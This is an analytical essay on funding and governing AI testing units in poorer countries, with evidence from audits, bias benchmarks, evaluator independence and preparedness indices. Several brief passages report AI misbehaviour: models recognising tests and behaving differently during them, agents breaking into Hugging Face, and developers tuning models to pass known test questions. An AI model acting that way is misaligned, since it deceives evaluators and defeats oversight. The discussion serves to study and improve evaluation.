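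The developers reported a score of 0.94, which means that if you picked one child whom the state had separated from their family and one whom it hadn't, the model would rank the separated child higher 94 per cent of the time. Separation was rare, at about three children in 1,000, and at the alert threshold the model caught only 73 per cent of these cases. Among 10,000 children, it would issue about 500 alerts, catch 22 of the 30 separations and miss eight. A caseworker who had heard only the 0.94 score might wrongly assume that a child without an alert was safe.

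The developers' decision to predict separation from home was also questionable. They chose it because they could predict it best, but many children suffer serious abuse without the state ever removing them. The model scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, even though the developers had left them out of the training data.

The audit makes a strong case for testing systems in use, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard are auditors themselves, so they aren't neutral about how much auditing is needed, and much of their evidence comes from their own work. Their description of the institutes is also too sweeping. Members of the international network have jointly tested models for privacy, fraud and failures in several languages, and Singapore's institute has published guidance on testing whole systems. A fairer description is that the institutes have done far less of this work than the number of systems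 in use would justify.

Governments in these regions don't all want the same thing. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes four categories of risk in the African Union's 2024 AI strategy. Environmental risks include electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies. System-level risks cover bias and data protection, structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI, and risks to African values cover misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Biological weapons don't appear in this account of the strategy. According to Dias, fraud is a leading concern in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island nations worry about the environment and about who controls indigenous data. But leaders at the Barbados summit also wanted protection from dangerous models, so severe risks are not a purely Northern interest.

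Severe risk is a much stronger reason to fund tests somewhere than to have a small new unit run them. Expected deaths measure how important a problem is, but a funder also needs to know how much five engineers in Lusaka could reduce it. If well-equipped institutes have already spent months testing a model for biological risks, another team with less access and no biologists would add very little. But if the Lusaka engineers don't test the local welfare system, probably nobody will. A funder who cared only about preventing the most harm might therefore pay established institutes to study pathogens and pay the Zambian team to test welfare software.

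There are two exceptions. Every government needs someone who can understand a warning from a foreign institute and get it to the right official quickly, which might be a part-time job for one person. A local team could also check better than most foreign teams whether a model refuses dangerous requests in the local language too. The results would matter to both the funder and local police. The team would have to handle hazardous material carefully, and it might do better to translate the most dangerous questions for a secure laboratory abroad than to keep the answers itself.

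The critics' position also has a problem, because "the country" may not want to test the systems that most need it. In the child-welfare case, the institution that had funded the system prompted the audit, and the institutions that commissioned the audit never published the report. Families had the strongest interest in the test but no say in it, while the ministry had little to gain from learning that its model missed a quarter of the cases. A ministry in that position could use its ownership of the testing agenda to protect itself.

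Courts can sometimes give such people a say. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups challenged the city's use of facial recognition to find fugitives. A court, rather than a donor or the city government, ordered technical examinations of the system. These showed that someone had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list of fugitives, and the courts declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. But this works only where citizens can find out about a system, afford a lawyer and expect a judge to listen.

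### Rewriting a bias test for India

Even when everyone agrees to test for the same thing, such as prejudice, outsiders may not know what to look for. The Indian version of the BBQ bias benchmark shows how much of a test depends on local knowledge.

American researchers created the original and chose categories of bias that mattered in the United States, such as race, disability and sexual orientation. Each question briefly describes two people and asks which of them did something. The model can name either person or answer that it can't tell. In half of the questions, the description doesn't settle the matter, so "can't tell" is correct, and a model that keeps naming the person who fits a stereotype shows bias. The other half include a fact that settles it, to test whether the model answers correctly even when the answer goes against the stereotype.

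To illustrate the scoring, suppose a model gets 100 questions that it can't settle and correctly answers "can't tell" to 70. It names someone in the other 30, and 24 of those answers fit the stereotype.

- Lean towards the stereotype when it names someone: 2 × (24 ÷ 30) − 1 = 0.6
- Adjusted for how often it wrongly names someone: 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18

A score of 0 means the model leans neither toward the stereotype nor against it, and 1 means it follows the stereotype every time. But a model could score 0 on every category in the original and still be deeply prejudiced about caste, because no question mentions caste.

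The Indian evaluators first rewrote the question set by hand. A new question might describe two medical students, one Brahmin and one Dalit (from the castes that others once treated as "untouchable"), and ask which of them didn't deserve a place. Indian colleges reserve some places for disadvantaged castes, so an Indian reader would recognise the prejudice at once. An outsider who had read about caste might write a much cruder question or miss indirect forms of the prejudice. For example, a landlord who asks whether a tenant eats meat may be asking about caste or religion.

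Annotators then checked the questions, and the choice of annotators matters a great deal. Upper-caste graduates in Delhi might approve questions that a Dalit farm worker would find naive. Local control doesn't guarantee local knowledge, because every country has its own insiders and outsiders.

The next step was translation, which can bias this kind of test in ways that don't show in the English version. Hindi verbs often change with the gender of the person doing the action, so if the two people in the question are a man and a woman, the translation of "Who arrived late?" can hint that the answer is the man.

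The scoring also had to change, because the original formula requires one stereotyped answer per question, which is harder to identify when caste, religion and region overlap. The evaluators tested the models only after all this work. They used another language model as the judge, which could itself be biased about caste.

A donor could have paid for this work but would have struggled to specify it. If the grant agreement had required the evaluators to run BBQ on five models and report the scores, they could have met its terms in a week without learning anything about caste. They did save a lot of time by borrowing BBQ's American format, but other Indian evaluators decided that adaptation wasn't enough and wrote new frameworks. A donor that wants useful results should let the local team choose between adapting a test and writing a new one, and should pay for the months of preparation as well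 as the test.

### Ways to share the decision

Donors and governments could try to settle these disputes by dividing the agenda. Under a split mandate, the unit would spend part of its time on the donor's priorities and part on local ones. Alternatively, a local board could control some of the budget. Neither arrangement seems to have a track record in AI testing, so the case for each rests on predictions of how it would work.

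Under a split mandate, a unit with five testers might give 40 per cent of its time, the equivalent of two people, to severe risks. Two people can test whether a model's safeguards work in Bemba or Bengali, but they can't run a serious study of how much the model would help someone make a pathogen. A donor that insists on a share of the unit's time should therefore choose tests that suit a small team.

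The local share would also tend to shrink. The donor's tests come with a deadline and a progress report, and the donor can withhold the next payment if they are late. A midwife waiting for someone to check a chatbot has no such leverage. After a year, the donor's share might easily have grown from 40 to 70 per cent. The unit could guard against this by assigning named staff to local work and publishing how many days it spends on local and donor work.

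A board could do more if it controlled engineers' time as well as money. In the earlier example of a 15-person unit that costs $900,000 a year, a donor might let a local board decide how to spend a quarter of the budget, or $225,000. If the board gets only cash, it can pay for translators and computing but must still ask the unit's director to release engineers. It would be better off with four engineers at $36,000 each ($144,000) and the remaining $81,000 for tests, because it could then get a test done without asking the director for staff.

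The board's membership matters just as much. Officials from five ministries would probably agree not to test each other's systems. Patients' groups, trade unions and a data protection authority would have less reason to avoid those tests. The rules could let any three of nine members add a system to the list, and require the unit to explain publicly if it doesn't test that system. Members will also stop coming if their meetings don't lead to action. Researchers at UNU-WIDER, a UN research institute, found in their work on ownership that groups outside government lost interest in consultations when nobody followed up on the recommendations.

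Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose instead that funders require an independent evaluation of every AI system they pay for, scaled to the system's power over people, and include the cost in the project's budget. They know of no major funder that makes such an evaluation a binding condition. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development is $350 million to $600 million a year. If funders set aside 5 per cent of that, they would provide $17.5 million to $30 million a year for testing, many times what India has initially allocated to AI trust and safety.

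This would increase funders' power, even though their priorities helped to create the problem. Galdon Clavell and Magaard instead propose basing evaluators in the regions where the systems operate. That would help, especially if local experts and the people affected also choose the questions. A donor can also more easily justify overriding a ministry that doesn't want anyone to examine its own software than one that would rather not study pathogens. Refusing to have the software examined may harm people who never agreed to the system, whereas a donor can fund pathogen research at another laboratory.

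For everything else, a donor could give the board the right to drop one of the donor's preferred tests each year without losing any funding. The donor would sometimes lose a test it cared about, but could then pay an established institute to run it.

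## Whether a funded evaluator can be independent

A local board can choose the right system to test and still get a useless report if the testers have too much to lose by being honest. An evaluator is captured when it softens, narrows or withholds its findings because someone with a stake in the result could take away something it needs.

Suppose a team tests a health ministry's chatbot. If the vendor pays for the audit, it can hire a more lenient auditor next year. If the foundation that paid for the chatbot also pays the testers' salaries, it can let their grant lapse. If the team needs the developer's permission to examine the underlying model, the developer can refuse next time. The testers know this, so they may feel pressure to soften their findings even if nobody threatens them.

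The best evidence on capture concerns auditors whom the audited firm pays, and it comes from factories in India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict because auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

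But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

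The researchers worked with the board to try a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
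- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks (back-checks).
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of these plants didn't know this might happen. They had reported that 93 per cent of the plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. The back-checks found that 59 per cent of the plants were above it. Auditors had put 73 per cent of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, probably because a reading there looked compliant without looking suspiciously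 good. In the back-checks, 19 per cent of readings fell in that band.

The new rules made auditors far more honest. The table covers all pollutants, and the percentages are approximate.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, which the researchers attribute to false reports | 29 points | 5 points |

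False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement can't have come just from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting probably continued, since auditors under the new rules still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

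About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, almost entirely because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most reason to cut because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The board issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

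The result for pollution is less secure than the one for honesty. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules, and capping these readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine, such as the plants' records of earlier violations. They also estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

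### What AI auditors could copy

The biggest gap in the evidence is that every plant under the new rules got all four reforms together. The researchers had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they thought some would fail alone. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody checked them. Even if its readings might be back-checked, an auditor would have a reason to be lenient if it hoped the plant would hire it again. This reasoning is persuasive, but a government that can afford only two of the reforms has no experimental evidence on which two to choose.

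Paying auditors for accuracy may have mattered. When the payments began, auditors reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more pollution at plants under the new rules. But the payments began for all those plants at once, at the start of the year, so another change at that time could have contributed.

A central pool to pay auditors would be the simplest part to copy. Suppose a country audits 20 AI systems a year at $10,000 each and pays a second team $10,000 per audit to repeat four of them. A regulator could cover the $240,000 total by charging vendors $12,000 per system, and pay the auditors itself. In Gujarat, however, the researchers raised the money for the pool, so the experiment doesn't show that companies would accept such a charge. Gujarat's industry had gone to court, unsuccessfully, to end even the ordinary audits.

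Somebody also has to run the pool and assign the auditors. In Gujarat the researchers did this, and they owned no factories. A ministry that owns several of the AI systems would be a poor choice, as would a body that both promotes and certifies AI.

Random assignment works only if there are enough auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample, but a small country might have only two teams that can audit an AI system. Such a country could share a list of approved auditors with its neighbours, which would also make it less likely that an auditor went to university with the vendor's manager. Annual reassignment could be wasteful because auditors need time to learn a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A single, non-renewable three-year term would give the auditor time to learn the system without giving it a reason to please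 the vendor.

Back-checks should be cheaper for software than for factories. A second team could put 100 of the auditor's questions to the chatbot the next day without leaving the office. But the vendor may have updated the model overnight, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the second team's results could differ even if the auditor was honest. The vendor would therefore have to keep the audited version available until the second team had finished, and the two teams would have to compare averages over many answers.

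A more serious difficulty is that AI auditors often have to decide what to measure, whereas Gujarat's regulations specified it. An auditor can protect a vendor by choosing easy questions and reporting the answers truthfully, and repeating those questions would reveal nothing wrong. A regulator could plant a fault in a copy of the chatbot, such as unsafe advice about a common medicine, and see whether the auditor finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind. Planting faults would also let the regulator pay auditors for accuracy, although they might learn to look for planted faults and neglect real ones.

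Even honest audits may change little if nobody acts on them. In the year before the experiment, the pollution board had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants. Few countries have an AI regulator with similar power, so the fall in pollution is much harder to reproduce than the fall in false reports. A government that buys AI systems could at least withhold payment until the vendor fixes the problems the auditor found.

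The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges that did the back-checks might have started colluding with the auditors. A regulator with enough checkers could reduce this risk by rotating them.

### Money from companies and foundations

New testing bodies in poorer countries are more likely to depend on grants than on audit fees. A donor may simply want good tests, but some donors sell AI products or have paid for the systems that need testing.

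The Global Center on AI Governance, an African research and training organisation with a team of 13, discloses a mixture of public, corporate and foundation partners. It helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as funders of its two flagship projects, an African observatory on responsible AI and a global index of how countries govern it. The same two funders support its African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the center leads with the University of Cape Town.

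Companies and foundations appear as partners in other projects:

| Partner | Project |
|---|---|
| Google | A fully funded course on the economics of AI in Africa |
| Google | Training for African data protection authorities, and a white paper on cloud policy |
| Meta | Work on aligning AI governance in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey |
| Gates Foundation | Research on generative AI and development problems in poorer countries |
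| Luminate, a foundation | A report on technology and justice in Africa |

Google sells cloud services and Meta develops AI models, so readers of this work would want to know about the partnerships. But the disclosure is not evidence that either company influenced the findings. These projects are research and teaching, not audits of the partners' own products, so the results from Gujarat don't apply to them directly.

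Google's philanthropic arm also funds a programme to teach advanced AI at African universities. *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that it has started in South Africa with lecturers from five universities. Such courses could train some of the testers these countries lack. But the lecturers' independence would be at risk if they later had to judge Google's products while waiting to hear about their next grant.

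Companies and aid agencies can also be members of networks that link Africa and Asia. The Global South Network's 15 members include research and civil society groups in India and a laboratory owned by the technology firm Cognizant. The Global Center also runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from five African countries, India and Indonesia, in which Germany's aid agency takes part. Members can learn a lot from a company, but it should not be present when they discuss tests of its products.

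As safeguards, the Global Center names its partners for each project, has a board of directors and an international advisory board, and bans promotional or paid content in its online review. Its variety of funders also helps, because it could more easily survive losing any one of them. These measures are useful but much weaker than the rules in Gujarat. Disclosure helps readers see where to be suspicious, but it doesn't reduce what the evaluator would lose by offending a funder.

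A funder's share of the budget matters more than who the funder is. Suppose a testing unit spends $400,000 a year. If an AI company gives it $20,000 for a course, the unit can publish a damning report on the company and cancel the course if the company withdraws its money. If the company gives $200,000, half the staff could lose their jobs after the same report, and a sudden loss of funding on that scale can ruin any donor-funded body. The unit could accept no more than, say, 10 per cent of its budget from any company whose products it tests, and never spend that money on the tests. The same limit should apply to a foundation that has paid for a health chatbot when the unit tests that chatbot.

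### The price of better access

Free use of a company's model is also a gift that testers find hard to refuse. Dias reports that access to closed models can cost thousands of dollars, so free credit could decide whether a unit with a small budget runs a test at all. But a unit that pays can use the model as an ordinary customer, and the company may never know that a test took place. A few thousand dollars is a fairly low price for that, and donors could easily cover it.

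Open-weight models offer even more independence, because the developer can't take back a copy that testers have already downloaded. But testers still need processors to run it, and Dias cites a study that found 75 per cent of the world's clusters of AI processors in the United States and 15 per cent in China, leaving 10 per cent for all other countries. A tester who rents processors abroad no longer needs the developer's goodwill but depends on the cloud company, which may also sell AI models.

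Testing before release gives evaluators a chance to stop a dangerous product from reaching anyone, but they can test it only if the developer lets them. Until recently, developers often showed outsiders only the final version, shortly before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A company may use a model internally, where it could do serious damage, long before selling it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, not just on the model. Finally, models can recognise some tests and may behave differently during them.

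Apollo Research's main example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before the final version existed, so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside AI companies, but the argument is sound.

| Access | What testers can examine | Who can end it |
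|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | Answers from a released model | The provider |
| Downloaded weights | The model, including its internals | Nobody, once testers have a copy |
| Test before release | A nearly finished model | The developer |
| Work inside the company | Training, internal use, decisions and staff | The developer, unless a law or contract prevents it |

The evaluators who have the most access to the most advanced closed models also depend most on the developer. A unit that tests a health chatbot can partly avoid this dependence because it mainly needs the finished product. If the purchase contract requires a test before every update, the testers also get access before release, and the vendor can't withdraw it without breaking the contract.

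### Evaluators inside American laboratories

In the United States, a few companies have begun to offer evaluators much deeper access. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly, and he committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work at the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

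Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That is $200 million a year each, about 100 times India's initial allocation for AI trust and safety. Some of the money will presumably pay for staff, which would make it even harder for a unit in Nairobi to keep its best testers.

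In October, Anthropic let in a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, including holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. METR will publish its results, and Anthropic can't veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some redaction is reasonable, since a report could help someone carry out an attack, but it would be safer if a third party settled disputes about what counts as sensitive.

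Critics doubt that such a team can restrain its host. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank, for example, can't dismiss its regulator. But Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, and a team that can publish without the company's approval is at least some check. A stronger test of METR's independence will come when it has something very damaging to report.

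The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In early December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

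In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods, state what they left out and submit their work to outside review. Desai's firm sells such audits and would probably gain from formal standards, but the criticism is fair. The accord has the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat, since each company hires its own auditor.

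Amodei has since proposed a law that would go beyond voluntary promises. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines its five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of progress at the frontier. A law could give evaluators a right of access that the company can't revoke, which METR lacks. But it would still need to specify who chooses and pays the evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledged in September that there was no settled system for funding them.

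### What this offers evaluators elsewhere

For now, evaluators in other countries get very little from these arrangements. The commitments the White House published don't reserve a role for foreign governments or testing bodies. The evaluators Anthropic has named as partners or possible partners are American or European. An American law might not help much either, since Congress would have little reason to open a US company's offices to officials from Zambia.

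They will at least be able to read what METR publishes. A small unit could never investigate how a company monitors its models, but it could use a METR report on the subject. It would need to note what the company had removed and which version METR had examined.

A seat on an embedded team would be more valuable. A Kenyan tester would learn in the same way as through twinning. However, the developer would have to agree, and the tester might well be offered a better-paid job before going home. A regional group of governments that buys AI together could ask for a seat as part of the deal.

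A local team could also send its questions instead of a person. Kenyan midwives and testers might write 200 questions in Kiswahili about emergencies in pregnancy and ask an embedded evaluator to run them on each new model before release. This would cost the developer almost nothing and wouldn't require it to show any secrets to a foreign government. The Kenyan team should keep another 200 questions to itself and run them through the paid interface after release. If the model did well on the first set and badly on the second, the team would have reason to suspect that the developer had corrected the model's answers to the first set without making it better at handling these emergencies in general.

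## How to tell working capacity from its appearance

An AI testing unit can be honest and independent of any company but still be bad at finding faults. Its funder might not notice for years, because most programmes report whatever is easiest to count.

### Four things to count

Inputs are what a programme provides, such as money, courses and computers. Forms are what an institution has on paper, such as laws, offices and written procedures. Performance is how well the institution does its work, for instance whether its tests give correct results. Consequences are what changes because of that work, such as a vendor fixing a dangerous chatbot or a ministry withdrawing it.

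Imagine an institute at the end of a three-year grant.

| Measure | Target | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $3 million spent, 60 officials trained | $3 million, 64 officials | 100% |
| Forms | A law, 20 filled posts, 12 written procedures | All in place | 100% |
| Performance | Eight tests that an outside team can confirm | None | 0% |
| Consequences | Four unsafe systems fixed or withdrawn | None | 0% |

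The institute published eight test reports, but its engineers tested the free public versions of the chatbots instead of the ones ministries had bought, and graded the answers with software that handled the language badly. When an outside team repeated the tests, its results supported none of the eight conclusions. No ministry had changed anything, because the reports had rated every chatbot safe.

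The institute's average score is 50 per cent, which might look like a promising start. If the donor had simply counted published reports, the average would have been 75 per cent. WHO's tool for medicines regulators avoids this problem by rating each regulator at the level of its weakest function.

Inputs and forms are still worth counting, because a new unit has little else to show in its first year, and one with no staff or budget will fail. Consequences can be misleading by themselves. A good unit might get nothing withdrawn because vendors fix their products before submitting them. A funder therefore needs to know how well the unit tests products before interpreting a zero in the last row.

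*Evaluation Capacity Development* (Carter, 2013) reports that in a neighbouring field, the evaluation of public programmes, professional associations of evaluators increased from 15 in the mid-1990s to more than 125, with most of the growth in poorer countries. An expert whom Carter consulted thought many were "stronger on paper than reality". That is one person's opinion, and there was little research to test it, but the number of associations doesn't show whether they work well either.

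### Health-security ratings and COVID-19

Epidemic preparedness is one of the few fields where researchers could check scores based largely on forms against later events. In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Economist Intelligence Unit and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. The index combined answers to 140 questions, such as whether a country had a plan for health emergencies. The United States came first with 83.5, and the average was 40.2.

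WHO supports a separate rating, the Joint External Evaluation, in which a government volunteers to have outsiders check its capacities in 19 areas. Each item gets a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity).

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the index and WHO's Joint External Evaluation with reported COVID-19 deaths in the first half of 2020. The two ratings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly. But neither predicted success against the virus. Better-rated countries tended to report more deaths per million people, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for WHO's rating. In a fuller analysis, neither rating predicted deaths, but each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about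 10 per cent more deaths.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* that the United States scored 82 per cent on WHO's rating and Bangladesh 46 per cent, but COVID-19 deaths per million were four times higher in the United States. They add that Americans are older and have more of the illnesses that make the disease dangerous.

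Defenders of the ratings object that countries with good laboratories find more of their COVID-19 deaths. According to *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, governments had reported 5.94 million deaths by the end of 2021, while an estimated 18.2 million more people had died than in normal times. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that official counts captured 74.6 per cent of COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries and 8.81 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Among countries with similar incomes, those with higher index scores also had more complete counts.

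This objection is sound, and correcting for it can reverse the result. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, in 183 countries. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people it would have lost if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age. The adjustment changed the correlation with the index from a weak 0.11 to −0.39, so better-rated countries tended to have fewer excess deaths once age was taken into account. Still, this correlation accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries (0.39 squared).

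The favourable result also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. It disappeared when the researchers used figures from WHO or *The Economist*, which they say rely more on reported deaths. Some of the researchers were staff of NTI, which helps produce the index, according to the GHS Index website. To their credit, the researchers published the unfavourable check alongside the main result.

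*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) corrected for under-reporting and age, and found no meaningful link between preparedness ratings and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted each other and their government, and where corruption was lower, had fewer infections. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used only countries with complete monthly death records, which makes the counts more reliable but leaves out most poor countries. Better-rated countries had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker and mostly not statistically significant within advanced economies and within emerging economies.

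| Study | Countries and period | Deaths in better-rated countries |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Worldwide, first half of 2020 | More reported deaths, but no clear link in a fuller analysis |
| Ledesma and colleagues, 2023 | 183, 2020–21 | Fewer, but only on one of three sets of estimates |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177, January 2020 to September 2021 | No meaningful link |
| Jang and colleagues | 59, 2020–24 | Fewer in 2020–21, with little link among similar economies |

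The other defence of the ratings is that they were meant to show governments and donors which capacities were missing, not to predict deaths. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) makes this argument. A country needs laboratories and stockpiles, but it also needs leaders who use them and citizens who trust the leaders' advice. NTI's *Risky Business* made a similar point about the American response. According to NTI, the United States had received the lowest possible score for public confidence in government but still came first overall because it scored so well on other measures.

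Some evidence supports this defence. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, found that countries with better WHO ratings had fewer deaths from familiar infectious diseases in 2019, after allowing for wealth and access to health care. These countries had no such advantage with COVID-19. The ratings may therefore be a useful guide to routine work but a much weaker guide to how a country will handle a new emergency. Jain and colleagues also point out that WHO's rating mostly records whether policies and systems exist, because their quality is harder to demonstrate.

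The index is useful as a list of gaps even if it can't forecast a pandemic, but a high rank also makes a country look safe, and a minister whose country ranks low will want to raise its rank. A 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues found that the correlation with deaths was −0.60 for government effectiveness, −0.27 for emergency planning, −0.14 for the strength and quality of laboratories, and −0.03 for emergency response operations. A ranking of countries by their AI laws and institutes might likewise mainly measure how well they are governed.

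### Why better indicators are rare

Donors have long known that counting courses isn't enough. Vallejo and Wehn (2016), in *Capacity Development Evaluation*, reviewed evaluators' methods and concluded that none adequately captures the effect of capacity programmes. Their paper reviews other people's work, so it is better for understanding the problem than for measuring how common it is.

Much of the trouble begins with the contract. Donors usually want a logical framework, a table that lists a project's goals and the indicators for measuring progress. Staff have to fill it in before they know much about the organisation they will help, so they choose things they know they can count, such as graduates or revised curricula. Once work begins, staff are short of time and the donor is watching the indicators, so meeting them becomes the goal.

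Timing makes this worse, because better skills take a while to produce better work and the budget rarely covers checks after the project closes. Carter cites an estimate that most countries need more than a decade to build a good system for evaluating their own programmes.

Vallejo and Wehn also argue that fixed targets can misrepresent how capacity develops. People learn by dealing with problems that nobody planned for. Suppose a grant requires an AI testing unit to complete 12 tests in a year. In March, the engineers notice that their grading software marks dangerous answers in the local language as safe. They spend four months building a better method and finish only five tests. The unit has fallen far short of the grant's target, although it is far more capable than a unit that ran all 12 tests with the faulty software.

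Hitting a target can also hide a weakness. Vallejo and Wehn retell an example from Rosalind Eyben, a former British aid official, about the campaign against polio. The campaign eliminated the disease everywhere except in four countries, but two years later polio was back in 19 others. Eyben blamed the pursuit of the target, which left too little attention for the changes that would have kept the disease away.

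Vallejo and Wehn accept that evaluators who reject firm indicators can define capacity so loosely that every project appears to improve it. They would keep measuring and combine the numbers with accounts of unplanned changes, but they say such methods still need development. An AI testing grant could sensibly fix what the unit must be able to do and let it decide how. For example, the grant could drop the 12 tests and require the unit to find faults that somebody else already knows about.

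### How laboratories check their answers

Proficiency testing is a routine way to tell whether a medical laboratory can produce correct results. An outside body sends the laboratory samples to test, then compares the reported results with the correct answers, which it already knows.

*Multicenter External Quality Assessment Program for PCR Detection of Mycobacterium ulcerans* describes a scheme to check how well laboratories detect the bacterium that causes Buruli ulcer, a disfiguring skin disease. Two centres that work with WHO sent coded specimens to laboratories in countries including Benin, Cameroon, Ghana, Australia and Germany. They changed the order of the codes from one set to the next so that laboratories couldn't copy each other's answers. They also asked each laboratory about its methods, which can help explain wrong answers.

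Laboratories at specialised hospitals in northwest Ethiopia failed 32.4 per cent of 3,807 proficiency testing challenges between 2020 and 2022, according to *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services*. They failed 56.5 per cent in microbiology and 22.2 per cent in molecular biology. A donor who counted only equipment and qualifications would have missed this difference. The odds of failure were about seven times higher where staff hadn't corrected the cause of an earlier failure, and also where they reported a result without the proper unit of measurement, a mistake that is easy to fix.

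The overall failure rate fell from 40.3 per cent in 2020 to 20.6 per cent in 2022. The tests may have helped by showing staff what to fix, but there was no comparison group, and 2020 was a hard year for hospitals. *Five-Year Experience of the Groupe de Recherche Action en Santé (GRAS)* reports that a clinical laboratory in Burkina Faso kept its scores high for five years, so good results are possible in a poor country.

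### Twenty models, ten with planted defects

An AI version could work in much the same way, using altered copies of open-weight models. No such scheme seems to have a track record yet, so this is a proposal with invented numbers.

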